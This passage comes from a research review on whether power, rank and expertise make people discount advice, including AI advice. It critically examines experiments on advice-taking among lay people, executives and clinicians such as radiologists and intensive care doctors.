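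The third experiment tested this theory by having participants rate how confident and how competitive they felt after giving their final answers. With an expert adviser, high-power participants scored 5.70 out of 7 for competitiveness and low-power participants scored 4.32. With an average adviser, the scores were 5.04 and 4.82, which did not differ significantly. Participants who felt more competitive were more confident, and those who were more confident gave the advice less weight.

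That pattern matches the theory, but Tost and colleagues measured confidence and competitiveness after participants had responded to the advice, so the results can't establish which came first. Someone who has just overruled an expert may well report feeling confident and competitive as a result. In a fourth experiment, on a possible remedy, they asked half of the participants about confidence before showing the advice, and report that the timing made no substantive difference. The competitiveness questions also had little to do with the adviser. They were about whether competing against an opponent would be enjoyable and whether keeping score matters in games.

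Even if power does act through competitiveness and confidence, they explain less than a quarter of its effect. Tost and colleagues estimate that, with an expert adviser, the two together reduced weight on advice by 0.05. The overall difference between high-power and low-power participants in that experiment was 0.23, and it was larger with experts.

If powerful people discount advice because power inflates their confidence, they would discount it from any source, including software. Competitiveness would lead them to discount AI advice only if they saw the AI as a rival, and it isn't clear that a manager sees a risk score on a screen that way.

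### Why the two sets of results differ

Both teams report that power reduces the use of advice, but they found effects of different sizes. The difference in advice use between high-power and low-power participants was 0.49 in the second experiment by Tost and colleagues, and 0.09 and 0.06 in the two experiments by See and colleagues. Tost's second experiment and See's coin experiment both asked people to estimate the money in jars, yet by the papers' own measures, power accounted for about 35% of the relevant variation in Tost's experiment and about 5% in See's.

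The low-power participants in Tost's experiment gave advice an especially high average weight of 0.63, compared with meta-analysis averages of 0.39 overall and 0.48 for advisers described as high in quality. The two teams also found different effects of feeling powerless. Participants who wrote about lacking power used advice about as much as the neutral group in See's coin experiment, but significantly more than the neutral group in Tost's first experiment.

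None of the following innocent explanations seems large enough to account for a difference of five to eight times. Tost and colleagues paid for accuracy in every round, which may have made participants who doubted themselves more willing to take advice. They also kept negative weights, while See and colleagues counted them as zero, which would slightly raise See's averages. Tost's first three experiments used students, and powerful participants ignored advice less often in the fourth, which used adults recruited online. But See's tuition experiment also used students, and its effect was the smallest.

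The origin of the data is another reason for caution about Tost's results. One of the three authors is Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor. In March 2023 a Harvard committee concluded that she had committed research misconduct on all five allegations it examined, although one finding was not unanimous (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*). She denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

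Harvard's findings do not concern the paper on power and advice by Tost and colleagues (2012). The disputed papers date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026). The Harvard Crimson reports that the disputed 2012 paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which did not publish the paper by Tost and colleagues. The committee did not clear their paper either, because its conclusions covered only the allegations before it.

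The courts have also not settled whether Gino committed misconduct. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit, but stressed that the ruling did not decide that question (Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims, and Harvard's counterclaim for defamation is still pending.

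After Harvard acted, six researchers who had written papers with Gino set up Many Co-Authors, a public record of where the data in her papers came from. They contacted 143 co-authors of 138 papers, according to *About 'Many Co-Authors'* by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues. For the paper on power and advice, Many Co-Authors lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. Her co-authors on that paper, Tost and Larrick, both responded to the survey.

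In the Many Co-Authors questionnaire, "involved" could mean that a study ran on Gino's account with the survey service Qualtrics, that Gino managed the research assistants who ran it, or that Gino received the data from a third party. The organisers have not vetted the answers and do not vouch for them. The record is a reason to check these experiments, but neither the record nor large effects are evidence that anyone altered the data.

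A proper check would compare the published data with the original files. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, describes such a check of a 2020 study about networking. A forensic firm hired by Harvard compared the posted data with the file from Gino's Qualtrics account and found changes to 104 participants' ratings of how morally impure networking made them feel. According to Simmons, the paper's reported effect existed only in the posted version.

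The experiments on power and advice should count for little in estimating the size of the effect until someone makes a similar comparison for them or repeats them with new participants. The results from See and colleagues, who did not have Gino as a co-author, are the better guide. They suggest that feeling powerful lowers the weight people place on advice by between 0.06 and 0.09. The two teams had some contact, since Larrick gave See's team access to the participants for one of their surveys, but that survey did not involve the writing task.

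### Doubts about the writing task

See's experiments assume that a few minutes of writing can make people feel powerful long enough to change how they use advice. Other findings that relied on making people feel powerful have not replicated well. The Many Labs 3 project retested ten published findings in 20 university participant pools and an online sample, and found essentially no effect of writing about power on perspective taking. In 2015, Cusack and colleagues repeated research in which feeling powerful had appeared to improve motor performance, such as putting a golf ball, and found little or no benefit.

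Neither project tested advice taking, so neither directly contradicts See's results. The failure to replicate the original perspective-taking finding does weaken part of See and colleagues' argument, because they cited that finding as a reason to expect powerful people to neglect advice. However, their proposed mechanism does not depend on it, and perspective taking had no significant relationship with the use of advice in their own data.

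To check whether the writing task worked, See and colleagues asked participants how powerful the situation in their essay had made them feel, and Tost and colleagues asked how much power participants had felt in the experience they described. Someone can remember feeling powerful as a camp counsellor ten years ago without feeling powerful now, so the large differences on these questions show little more than that participants followed the instructions.

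The writing task could also raise confidence without changing felt power. People who write about being in charge may remember doing something well, and that memory could make them surer of their guesses about coins. An essay about a success that gave the writer no power over anyone would be a better comparison than a list of meals. If that essay reduced advice taking just as much, remembered competence would explain the effect, and giving someone authority over an AI system might not produce it.

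All participants in these experiments had the same decision authority. Everyone could keep their first answer, whatever they had written about, and nobody's rank changed. The experiments therefore did not directly test whether giving people the right to override advice makes them worse at using that advice.

### People who already feel powerful

The remaining evidence comes from measuring differences between people rather than from the writing task. In the first of their four studies, See and colleagues surveyed 208 people about to start a graduate business degree, most of them still in full-time work. They were 28 years old on average and had about seven people reporting to them. They rated their own power at work, including their authority over pay and hiring, power in the organisation and influence over decisions that affected others. The scale therefore mixes rank with felt power. About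 four coworkers per person, all peers rather than bosses or subordinates, then rated how far that person took colleagues' opinions into account and was open to reconsidering decisions.

The raw correlation between power and advice taking was −0.09, which is not statistically significant. With 208 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.22 and 0.05. The relationship became significant (a standardised coefficient of −0.12, p = .03) when the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and whether they considered the person a good leader.

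The adjustment for leadership is debatable. See and colleagues had a sensible reason to include it, since coworkers who like someone may rate them highly on everything, which could hide a real link between power and ignoring advice. But coworkers may also call someone a good leader partly because that person listens to them, in which case the adjustment removes some of the behaviour the study was trying to explain. Even the adjusted effect is small. A person who scored one point higher on the six-point power scale scored 0.05 points lower on the six-point advice scale.

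Among the fairly young professionals surveyed, neither length of service nor number of direct reports correlated significantly with advice taking, which matters for the distinction between kinds of authority. Nobody measured how good the colleagues' advice was, so the study cannot show whether the people who listened less were making a mistake.

The second study offers stronger evidence. See and colleagues asked 63 undergraduates to estimate the seven tuition fees and gave them the correct figures, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars but presented as another student's answers. They measured felt power by asking students how much they agreed with statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say." Students who felt more powerful gave the advice less weight, with a correlation of −0.33. After adjustment for initial accuracy, opinion of the adviser, mood and several other factors,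 each extra point on the seven-point power scale was associated with a drop of about 0.06 in the weight given to the advice.

The average first guess was wrong by $9,142, and students who felt powerful were about as inaccurate as the rest (the correlation between felt power and initial error was −0.04), so they had no good reason to trust themselves more. They were more confident, however, and adding confidence to the model roughly halved the link between power and advice taking. The main weakness is the small sample of 63 students, which means the true correlation between felt power and weight on advice could plausibly be as weak as −0.09 or as strong as −0.53. Nobody randomised how powerful the students felt, so some other personality difference could be responsible for the link.

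Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018) measured agency, a personality trait that covers assertiveness, independence and the drive to pursue one's own goals, in three studies with 793 people. Agency overlaps with felt power, although a person can be assertive without controlling what happens to anyone else. More agentic people took less advice, and their higher opinion of their own competence accounted for this. Communion, the tendency to be warm and concerned for others, was not consistently related to advice taking.

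Schultze and colleagues' findings seem to fit See's explanation, with agency in place of power, except that agentic people also made more accurate first estimates. This suggests that their lower use of advice was justified.

This does not contradict See's experiments, where people randomly assigned to the powerful group were no more accurate than the others but still took less advice. But it makes differences between real managers and their staff harder to interpret. If organisations tend to promote assertive people, and assertive people tend to be more accurate, managers would take less advice than their staff even if promotion changed nobody's behaviour, and some of that difference would be good judgement.

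## Laboratory experiments with algorithmic advice

No published experiment appears to have made people feel powerful, or measured how powerful they felt, and then recorded how much weight they gave to AI advice. In the closest experiments, professional forecasters gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, participants trained for a task were slightly more willing than untrained ones to take AI advice, and executives made worse forecasts after consulting ChatGPT.

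### Lay people and forecasting professionals

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. Bogert and colleagues later found a similar preference using photographs of crowds. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from earlier participants. Both labels were honest, because the advice was an average of earlier guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how someone would rate a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Researchers had long assumed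 that people distrust algorithms, and the 119 academic researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the dating result expected, on average, that people would prefer the human advice.

Even so, participants relied too little on the algorithm. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human adviser was one randomly chosen earlier participant, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314. An average of 314 independent guesses has so little random error that participants should have given it a weight close to 1, compared with the usual 0.5 for a single stranger. They gave the algorithm 0.34 and the stranger 0.24, so they underweighted the algorithm by much more, even though they preferred it.

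Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, with 70 professionals in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts about business and world events. The advice on the forecasts came from an online forecasting tournament, and the researchers told participants it came from either an algorithm or the tournament's forecasters.

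The professionals took much less advice than the lay people did (a standardised difference of 0.60). Lay people gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advisers, but the professionals discounted both heavily, which is egocentric discounting rather than algorithm aversion. Similarly, in an earlier study of human advice cited by Logg and colleagues, experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did.

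According to the paper, the professionals' resistance made them less accurate. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with advice labelled as human, but the lay people's were more accurate with advice labelled as algorithmic. However, some of the advice was bad, which weakens this conclusion.

| Question | Advice | What happened | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% likely | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
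| Will a North American or EU country, or the EU, impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% likely | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the UK invoke Article 50, to leave the EU, before July 2017? | 54% likely | Yes | 0.42 |

The error score, called a Brier score, runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Someone who copied all three recommendations would average 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 they would score by answering 50% to every question. On the sanctions question, anyone who started above 12% and moved towards the advice became less accurate.

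The experiment is good evidence that these professionals took less advice, but weak evidence that taking more would have helped them. The analysis adjusted for participants' self-reported familiarity with algorithms but not for the accuracy of their first forecasts, which may have been lower for the professionals. The accuracy comparison also left out the photograph question, where the advice was nearly perfect.

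The comparison between professionals and lay people is also weak evidence about authority, because it did not include participants' rank or how powerful they felt. Logg and colleagues did ask how often participants made forecasts at work. The professionals were older than the lay people (46 on average, against 39), and 67 of the 70 professionals were men. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups probably differed in many ways besides expertise.

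Researchers still cite the result as evidence that experts underuse algorithms. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites it alongside work by Bayer and colleagues that links expertise to lower trust in decision support systems. The paper also describes under-reliance among professionals as well documented. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) recounts an experiment in which radiologists rated advice as worse when it carried an AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. All of these comparisons involve people who were already experts, so they cannot separate the effects of expertise from those of everything else that comes with a career.

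### Training people into expertise

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who becomes an expert. *Training and AI Aversion*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, summarises a two-stage experiment of this kind from the university. Trained participants were slightly more accepting of AI advice than a control group with equal experience.

Gao, Wang and Wang (2021) registered what appears to be the same project under the title *Expertise, Personal Experience and Algorithm Aversion*. They planned for 1,200 people to make ten predictions each, with half finding out immediately how well they had done and the other half only later. Both groups would get the same practice, but only the first could learn from its mistakes along the way, so the design separates skill from length of experience.

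In the second stage, participants learned how the AI had performed compared with them. Trained participants reacted more strongly than the control group, cutting the weight they gave the AI's advice by more after it did worse than they had and relying on it more after it did better. Follow-up studies found that participants reacted more strongly to the AI's failure than to its success, and that the effect carried over to unrelated tasks. To test this carry-over, Gao and colleagues planned to train some people to predict exam scores from application profiles and then ask them to predict celebrities' body mass index from photographs, with the tasks reversed for others. The size of the AI's win or loss also seems to matter, since the smallest margins Gao and colleagues tried in a pilot for an earlier study in the series had little effect.

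Some reaction to the AI's record is sensible, since each result is evidence of its accuracy. But one result is weak evidence, and a bad prediction about exam scores is even weaker evidence about its predictions of body mass index. An overseer who reacts this way will probably reject correct advice just after a failure and accept wrong advice just after a success, without getting any better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

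The experiment suggests that skill alone does not make people resist AI advice. If so, the security professionals may have resisted it because of something else that tends to come with experience, such as confidence, rank or professional habit. However, a short training session does not reproduce a career well. The trained participants got immediate feedback on their mistakes, which could have made them more modest, while many professionals rarely get any. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* points out that physicians often never learn whether their diagnoses were right. They could therefore gain confidence over the years without being corrected. The business school's summary also gives no figures, so the "slight" increase in acceptance may be too small to matter.

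Gao, Wang and Wang (2022) registered a design, *Expertise, Personal Experience, and Algorithm Aversion (new study 1)*, that adds a comparison with a human adviser. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell whether trained people are especially hard on AI or would punish any adviser for a mistake.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

People of high rank can also trust AI too much. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

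This is the opposite of what one would expect if high rank simply made people ignore advice. The executives were free to keep their own forecasts, yet on average their forecasts got worse after they consulted the AI. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends and the executives' deference to it as an authority. In a group of peers, by contrast, someone may voice doubts, and people don't want to look naive.

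Optimistic bias in ChatGPT's answers may also have contributed. Princeton's (2026) notes on a talk by Clifton Green describe research on how language models forecast share returns. The models predicted average returns of about 2% a month, while the actual average was 1.12% in the following month and 1.3% historically. Asking for forecasts in a different format or pointing the models to research on the problem didn't help. An executive who took such a forecast at face value would become too optimistic even without a prior tendency to optimism.

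The experiment cannot show whether rank made a difference, because it had no junior comparison group. Junior staff might have trusted ChatGPT even more, in which case rank would have protected the executives somewhat. They might also have trusted it less or just as much. A manager's rank also doesn't imply skill at forecasting share prices, so the executives may have had good reason to look for help.

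A further weakness is that everyone forecast the same share, so their accuracy depended on one company's price, however many people took part. If Nvidia had risen sharply over the forecast period, the optimists might have seemed better forecasters than the cautious groups. The change in the executives' optimism is therefore more informative than the change in their accuracy. It shows that an AI can sway high-ranking people, but a fair measure of over-reliance would need many shares, including some that beat expectations and some that disappointed.

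### How competent the adviser seems

Whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a human depends heavily on how the experimenter describes each. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, reversed the preference by changing little more than the descriptions. In their first experiment, the advisers were an "artificial intelligence system" and another online worker, both of whom had supposedly outscored most earlier participants. People gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second experiment, the human adviser became a group of experts with years of experience, and the machine became an algorithm that combined several online workers' answers. People gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45.

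A third experiment compared six descriptions:

| Description of the adviser | Weight on advice |
|---|---|
| Group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 |
| AI that outscored most earlier participants | 0.61 |
| Computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
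| Worker who outscored most earlier participants | 0.41 |

A researcher who compared only the AI with the worker would report algorithm appreciation, while one who compared the algorithm with the experts would report algorithm aversion. Across all the descriptions, people gave machines an average of 0.56 and humans 0.52, a difference that was not significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the other two human advisers.

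Hou and Jung attribute these results to "expert power", the influence an adviser has because others see it as knowledgeable. It is separate from how powerful the person taking the advice feels. In the first two experiments, participants' ratings of each adviser's expert power accounted statistically for the whole difference in influence. However, as in the third experiment by Tost and colleagues, participants gave the ratings only after responding to the advice, so it isn't clear whether the perception of expert power or the influence came first.

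Two features of the experiments make the exact weights hard to apply elsewhere. First, the researchers kept data from only 47 of 120 participants in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They excluded some for failing attention checks, but others for moving far away from the advice or far beyond it, which could remove people who strongly distrusted an adviser. Second, the advice contained no useful information. The computer generated it by adding or subtracting a random 6 to 9 points from the participant's own answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The best weight on such advice is 0, though participants could not have known that, and a persuasive description led them to give it more weight.

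An impressive label on an AI system could easily influence overseers more than feeling powerful does, whether or not the system deserves the label. Changing the description of a human adviser from a high-scoring worker to a group of experts raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.28. In the experiments by See and colleagues, feeling powerful lowered that weight by 0.06 to 0.09. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

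More recent work also finds that people rely on algorithms without good evidence that the algorithms are better. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two stock forecasting experiments in which participants could buy advice from algorithms, financial experts or peers. Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice and relied on it as heavily as on the experts', although it was no more accurate than the alternatives.

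*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) found no clear preference. In a university course, 69 people played a city manager making forecasts, such as the number of applications for a grant. They received advice from a supposed city decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. The researchers used two methods to calculate how much weight participants gave the advice.

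| Adviser | Weight from pooled data | Average of participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI ranks first in the pooled calculation, but the human expert ranks first in the participant average. The results differ mainly because pooling gives more weight to rounds in which the advice is far from the participant's first forecast. If someone ignores advice that is 10 away from their forecast and moves 70 towards advice that is 100 away, the average weight is 0.35 but the pooled weight is 0.69. Participants in this study seem to have moved proportionally further when the gap was large, which is when advice can change a decision most.

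The ranking isn't reliable on either measure. The confidence interval for the pooled weight on enterprise AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79 and overlaps heavily with the other two. All participants also met the advisers in the same order and on different tasks, so task difficulty could explain the differences.

In the same study, participants could also ignore the AI by not looking at its recommendation, which weight on advice doesn't measure. In ten rounds, they could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a short code within a time limit. With a four-character code, they obtained the recommendation in 50.7% of rounds, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it. Some tried and ran out of time, but in many rounds people did not try. Weight on advice can't be calculated for an overseer who never opens the AI's recommendation, so an analysis of displayed recommendations would miss that person.

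### Felt power and advice from AI

The experiments so far vary expertise, training or the adviser's description, or recruit people who already have rank. None of them changes how powerful people feel. Fast and Schroeder (2020), in *Power and decision making*, discuss what might happen if one did. They argue that power affects decisions in at least two ways, by making people focus more on their goals and by bringing to mind what others expect of someone in their role. They also suggest that using AI could itself make people feel powerful, because a digital assistant that takes orders can resemble a person of low status. They considered it an open question whether power over an AI has the same psychological effects as power over people, and called for research on it.

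Their two mechanisms could have opposite effects. An overseer who focuses on getting decisions right may use a good AI more, while one who thinks a person in charge should make up their own mind may use it less.

If power acts through confidence, it should also reduce the use of AI advice, but experiments with algorithms give this only mixed support. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who were more confident in their initial guess of the man's weight did not rely significantly less on the advice. In another, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. People's regard for their own judgement clearly reduced their use of the algorithm, though most still preferred its estimate to their own.

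A direct test would be easy to design but would need many participants. Researchers could randomly assign people to write about having power or about something neutral, label the same advice as coming from an AI or a person, and make some of it wrong. The weight people give to advice varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in the weight-guessing experiment. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 240 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.09, or roughly 530 for a drop of 0.06. To show that power reduces the use of human advice but does not affect the use of AI advice, they would need about four times as many people in total.

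## Experiments with clinicians of different experience

Experienced doctors are usually harder to mislead with wrong AI advice than inexperienced ones, and there is little good evidence that they reject correct advice more often. Medicine suits these experiments because researchers often know the true diagnosis behind an old scan or photograph, so they can show it to doctors with right or wrong advice and see which advice the doctors accept. But they group the doctors by years of practice or specialist training, not by rank or felt power.

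### Wrong advice about scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

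| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group was 80% accurate when the AI was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong, but wrong advice may not explain the whole gap. The two figures come from different mammograms, and nobody read any without the AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. If the 12 mammograms with wrong advice happened to be harder, the radiologists would have misread more of them anyway. But difficulty is unlikely to be the only cause. When the AI suggested a category that was too high, inexperienced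 radiologists followed it much more than very experienced ones did (an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2). They also trusted the AI far more than themselves, rating its accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

The experiment also can't show how much correct advice each group used, because it included no readings done alone. All three groups were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right, but they could have reached that accuracy while accepting different shares of the correct advice. Suppose the very experienced radiologists would have been right on about 70% of those mammograms by themselves, and the inexperienced ones on about 40%. To reach the accuracy in the table, the very experienced would have needed a hit rate of only about 41%, and the inexperienced about 66%. The experiment is good evidence that experience protects against wrong advice, but it doesn't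 show whether experienced radiologists also reject more correct advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared how nine radiologists read brain scans with and without commercial AI software. The radiologists searched 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan both ways, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had flagged at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

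The three least experienced radiologists, who had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less, were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The least experienced also benefited most when the AI was right. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, while the most experienced went from 94% to 97%, missing one aneurysm instead of two. The experienced group made too few mistakes for us to estimate its hit rate.

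By following the AI's advice, the inexperienced radiologists found 11 more aneurysms but also recommended 12 more follow-up MRI scans of harmless spots. That seems worthwhile, since a missed aneurysm can kill. However, the study had only nine radiologists, and the groups differed in gender as well as experience. The three least experienced were all women, and the three most experienced were all men.

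### Right and wrong advice about ear infections

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment that yields both error rates. They showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 doctors and medical students in Sweden, who diagnosed each ear as normal, acutely infected or filled with fluid but not acutely infected. Immediately afterwards, participants diagnosed the same photographs again in a new order, with suggestions from an invented AI that was right about 18 of the 21.

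Hedman and colleagues summarise the results as ratios of bad outcomes to good ones, so lower is better. Their automation bias ratio covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Participants ended up wrong 174 times and stayed right 148 times, a ratio of 1.2. Their ratio for "detrimental algorithmic aversion" covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. Participants stayed wrong 746 times and ended up right 784 times, a ratio of about 0.95.

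The ratios are easier to compare as percentages. A ratio of 1.2 means 12 bad outcomes for every 10 good ones, so 55% of the outcomes were bad. Converted in this way, the ratios give an approximate hit rate and false alarm rate for each group:

| Participants | Automation bias ratio | False alarm rate | Aversion ratio | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 1.1 | 48% |
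| 78 doctors, up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 74 doctors, 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 0.75 | 57% |
| 34 doctors, 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 0.68 | 60% |

More experienced participants accepted more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. The most experienced doctors had the highest hit rate, but they should have had the lowest if seniority made doctors feel powerful and feeling powerful made them ignore advice. They were also the most confident in their own diagnoses, so confidence did not stop them from using correct advice.

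In signal detection terms, the students and the most experienced doctors were about equally willing to accept advice in general (c was about −0.1 for both). They differed in how well they told right advice from wrong (d′ was about −0.3 for the students and 0.3 for the most experienced doctors). The students' negative d′ means they were more likely to accept wrong advice than right advice.

The photographs probably explain part of that odd result. Without the AI, participants were right 67% of the time on the 18 photographs where the AI would be right, but only 41% of the time on the three where it would be wrong. Students were right 35% of the time on those three, barely better than guessing among three diagnoses. Someone who is right by luck has little reason to stick with the answer when an AI disagrees. The most experienced doctors were right 56% of the time on the same three photographs,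 so more of them probably knew why their answer was correct.

The rates also include changes of mind that the AI did not cause. When a participant was right at first and the AI agreed, the participant still switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time. Since there were three possible diagnoses, someone who ended up wrong had not necessarily adopted the AI's suggestion. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they seem unlikely to make experienced doctors look better at using correct advice if they were really worse.

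Incorrect AI advice misled the most experienced doctors, whose accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%. Hedman and colleagues wrongly write that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". The doctors' ratio of 0.9 means only that they kept a right answer slightly more often than they lost it.

One comparison does fit the idea that confidence makes people ignore advice. Men and women were about equally accurate without the AI, but men were more confident. The aversion ratio was 1.2 for men and 0.82 for women, which correspond to hit rates of about 45% and 55%. Both had an automation bias ratio of 1.2, so men were more resistant than women to correct advice but not to wrong advice. Men and women may also differ in other ways that affect how they use advice.

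### Experts on Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 22 doctors, including four experts on the disease, judged videos of it with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

According to the paper, the doctors disregarded correct AI indications in 16% of cases. That is a share of all decisions, including the majority in which the doctor was right from the start. In 240 decisions the doctor was wrong without the AI and the AI was right, and in 154 of these, or 64%, the doctor was still wrong with the AI's help. The paper's counts give the following rates for each group:

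| Doctors | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 71% | 74% |
| 18 non-experts | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) | 68% | 75% |

Of the experiments with clinicians, this one comes closest to suggesting that people of high standing fail to use correct advice. The experts were more confident than the others whether or not they were right, but only slightly more accurate without the AI. They corrected a smaller share of their mistakes and were no more likely to reject wrong advice. Their skill didn't justify using the advice less, because the AI was right 85% of the time. But the difference in hit rates could easily be due to chance, since it comes from 57 decisions by four people.

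Roser and colleagues base their claim about experts on even less evidence. They found that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was also right (p = .042), and they suggest algorithm aversion as a possible explanation. There were only 11 such changes, five by experts and six by non-experts. Algorithm aversion is also a strange explanation, because a doctor who trusted their own judgement over the AI's would have kept the original answer, which the AI supported. A few doctors probably saw something different when they watched the video again.

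In interviews, doctors often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI, except that it "did not feel right". The non-experts had been in practice for 10 years on average, compared with 15 for the experts, so the experiment mostly compares specialists with other established doctors.

### Experience, skill and rank

Greater skill can justify rejecting more advice, but this is a weak justification in the ear and oesophagus experiments, where the AI was more accurate than even the most experienced group. Doctors with at least 11 years of experience reached 80% accuracy on the eardrum photographs with the AI's help and would have reached 86% by copying its answers, although nobody had told them how accurate it was.

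None of these experiments can separate the effect of experience from that of rank or felt power. The researchers could not randomly assign years of practice, and they did not measure how powerful the doctors felt. Rank and experience did not always match, though. In the ear experiment, 11 of the 34 most experienced doctors were still trainees in general practice, while 10 of the 74 with 6 to 10 years of experience were already qualified general practitioners. Comparing trainees with qualified general practitioners who had practised for equally long would begin to isolate the effect of rank, but with groups this small, the comparison could detect only a very large effect.

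Rank also had little chance to affect the doctors' choices in the ear experiment, because they answered anonymously on their phones and no patient or colleague depended on their answers. On a ward, by contrast, a consultant may worry about looking indecisive in front of juniors, or may be used to making the final decision.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw an AI's recommendation, chose again, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended dose automatically. Four of the six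 recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low.

Senior doctors, with at least five years in intensive care, stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and juniors stopped 79%, a difference that was not significant. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, but not necessarily by mistake, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis and a doctor could reasonably prefer a different safe dose.

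Seniority made much more difference to whether doctors asked for help. Juniors wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. If requests for help count as catching the error, juniors caught 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Juniors did as well as seniors partly because they could refer the decision to someone more senior. A consultant has fewer people to ask, and may also feel less need to. Rank could affect oversight in this way without changing how much weight a doctor gives to the AI.

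### Advice from language models

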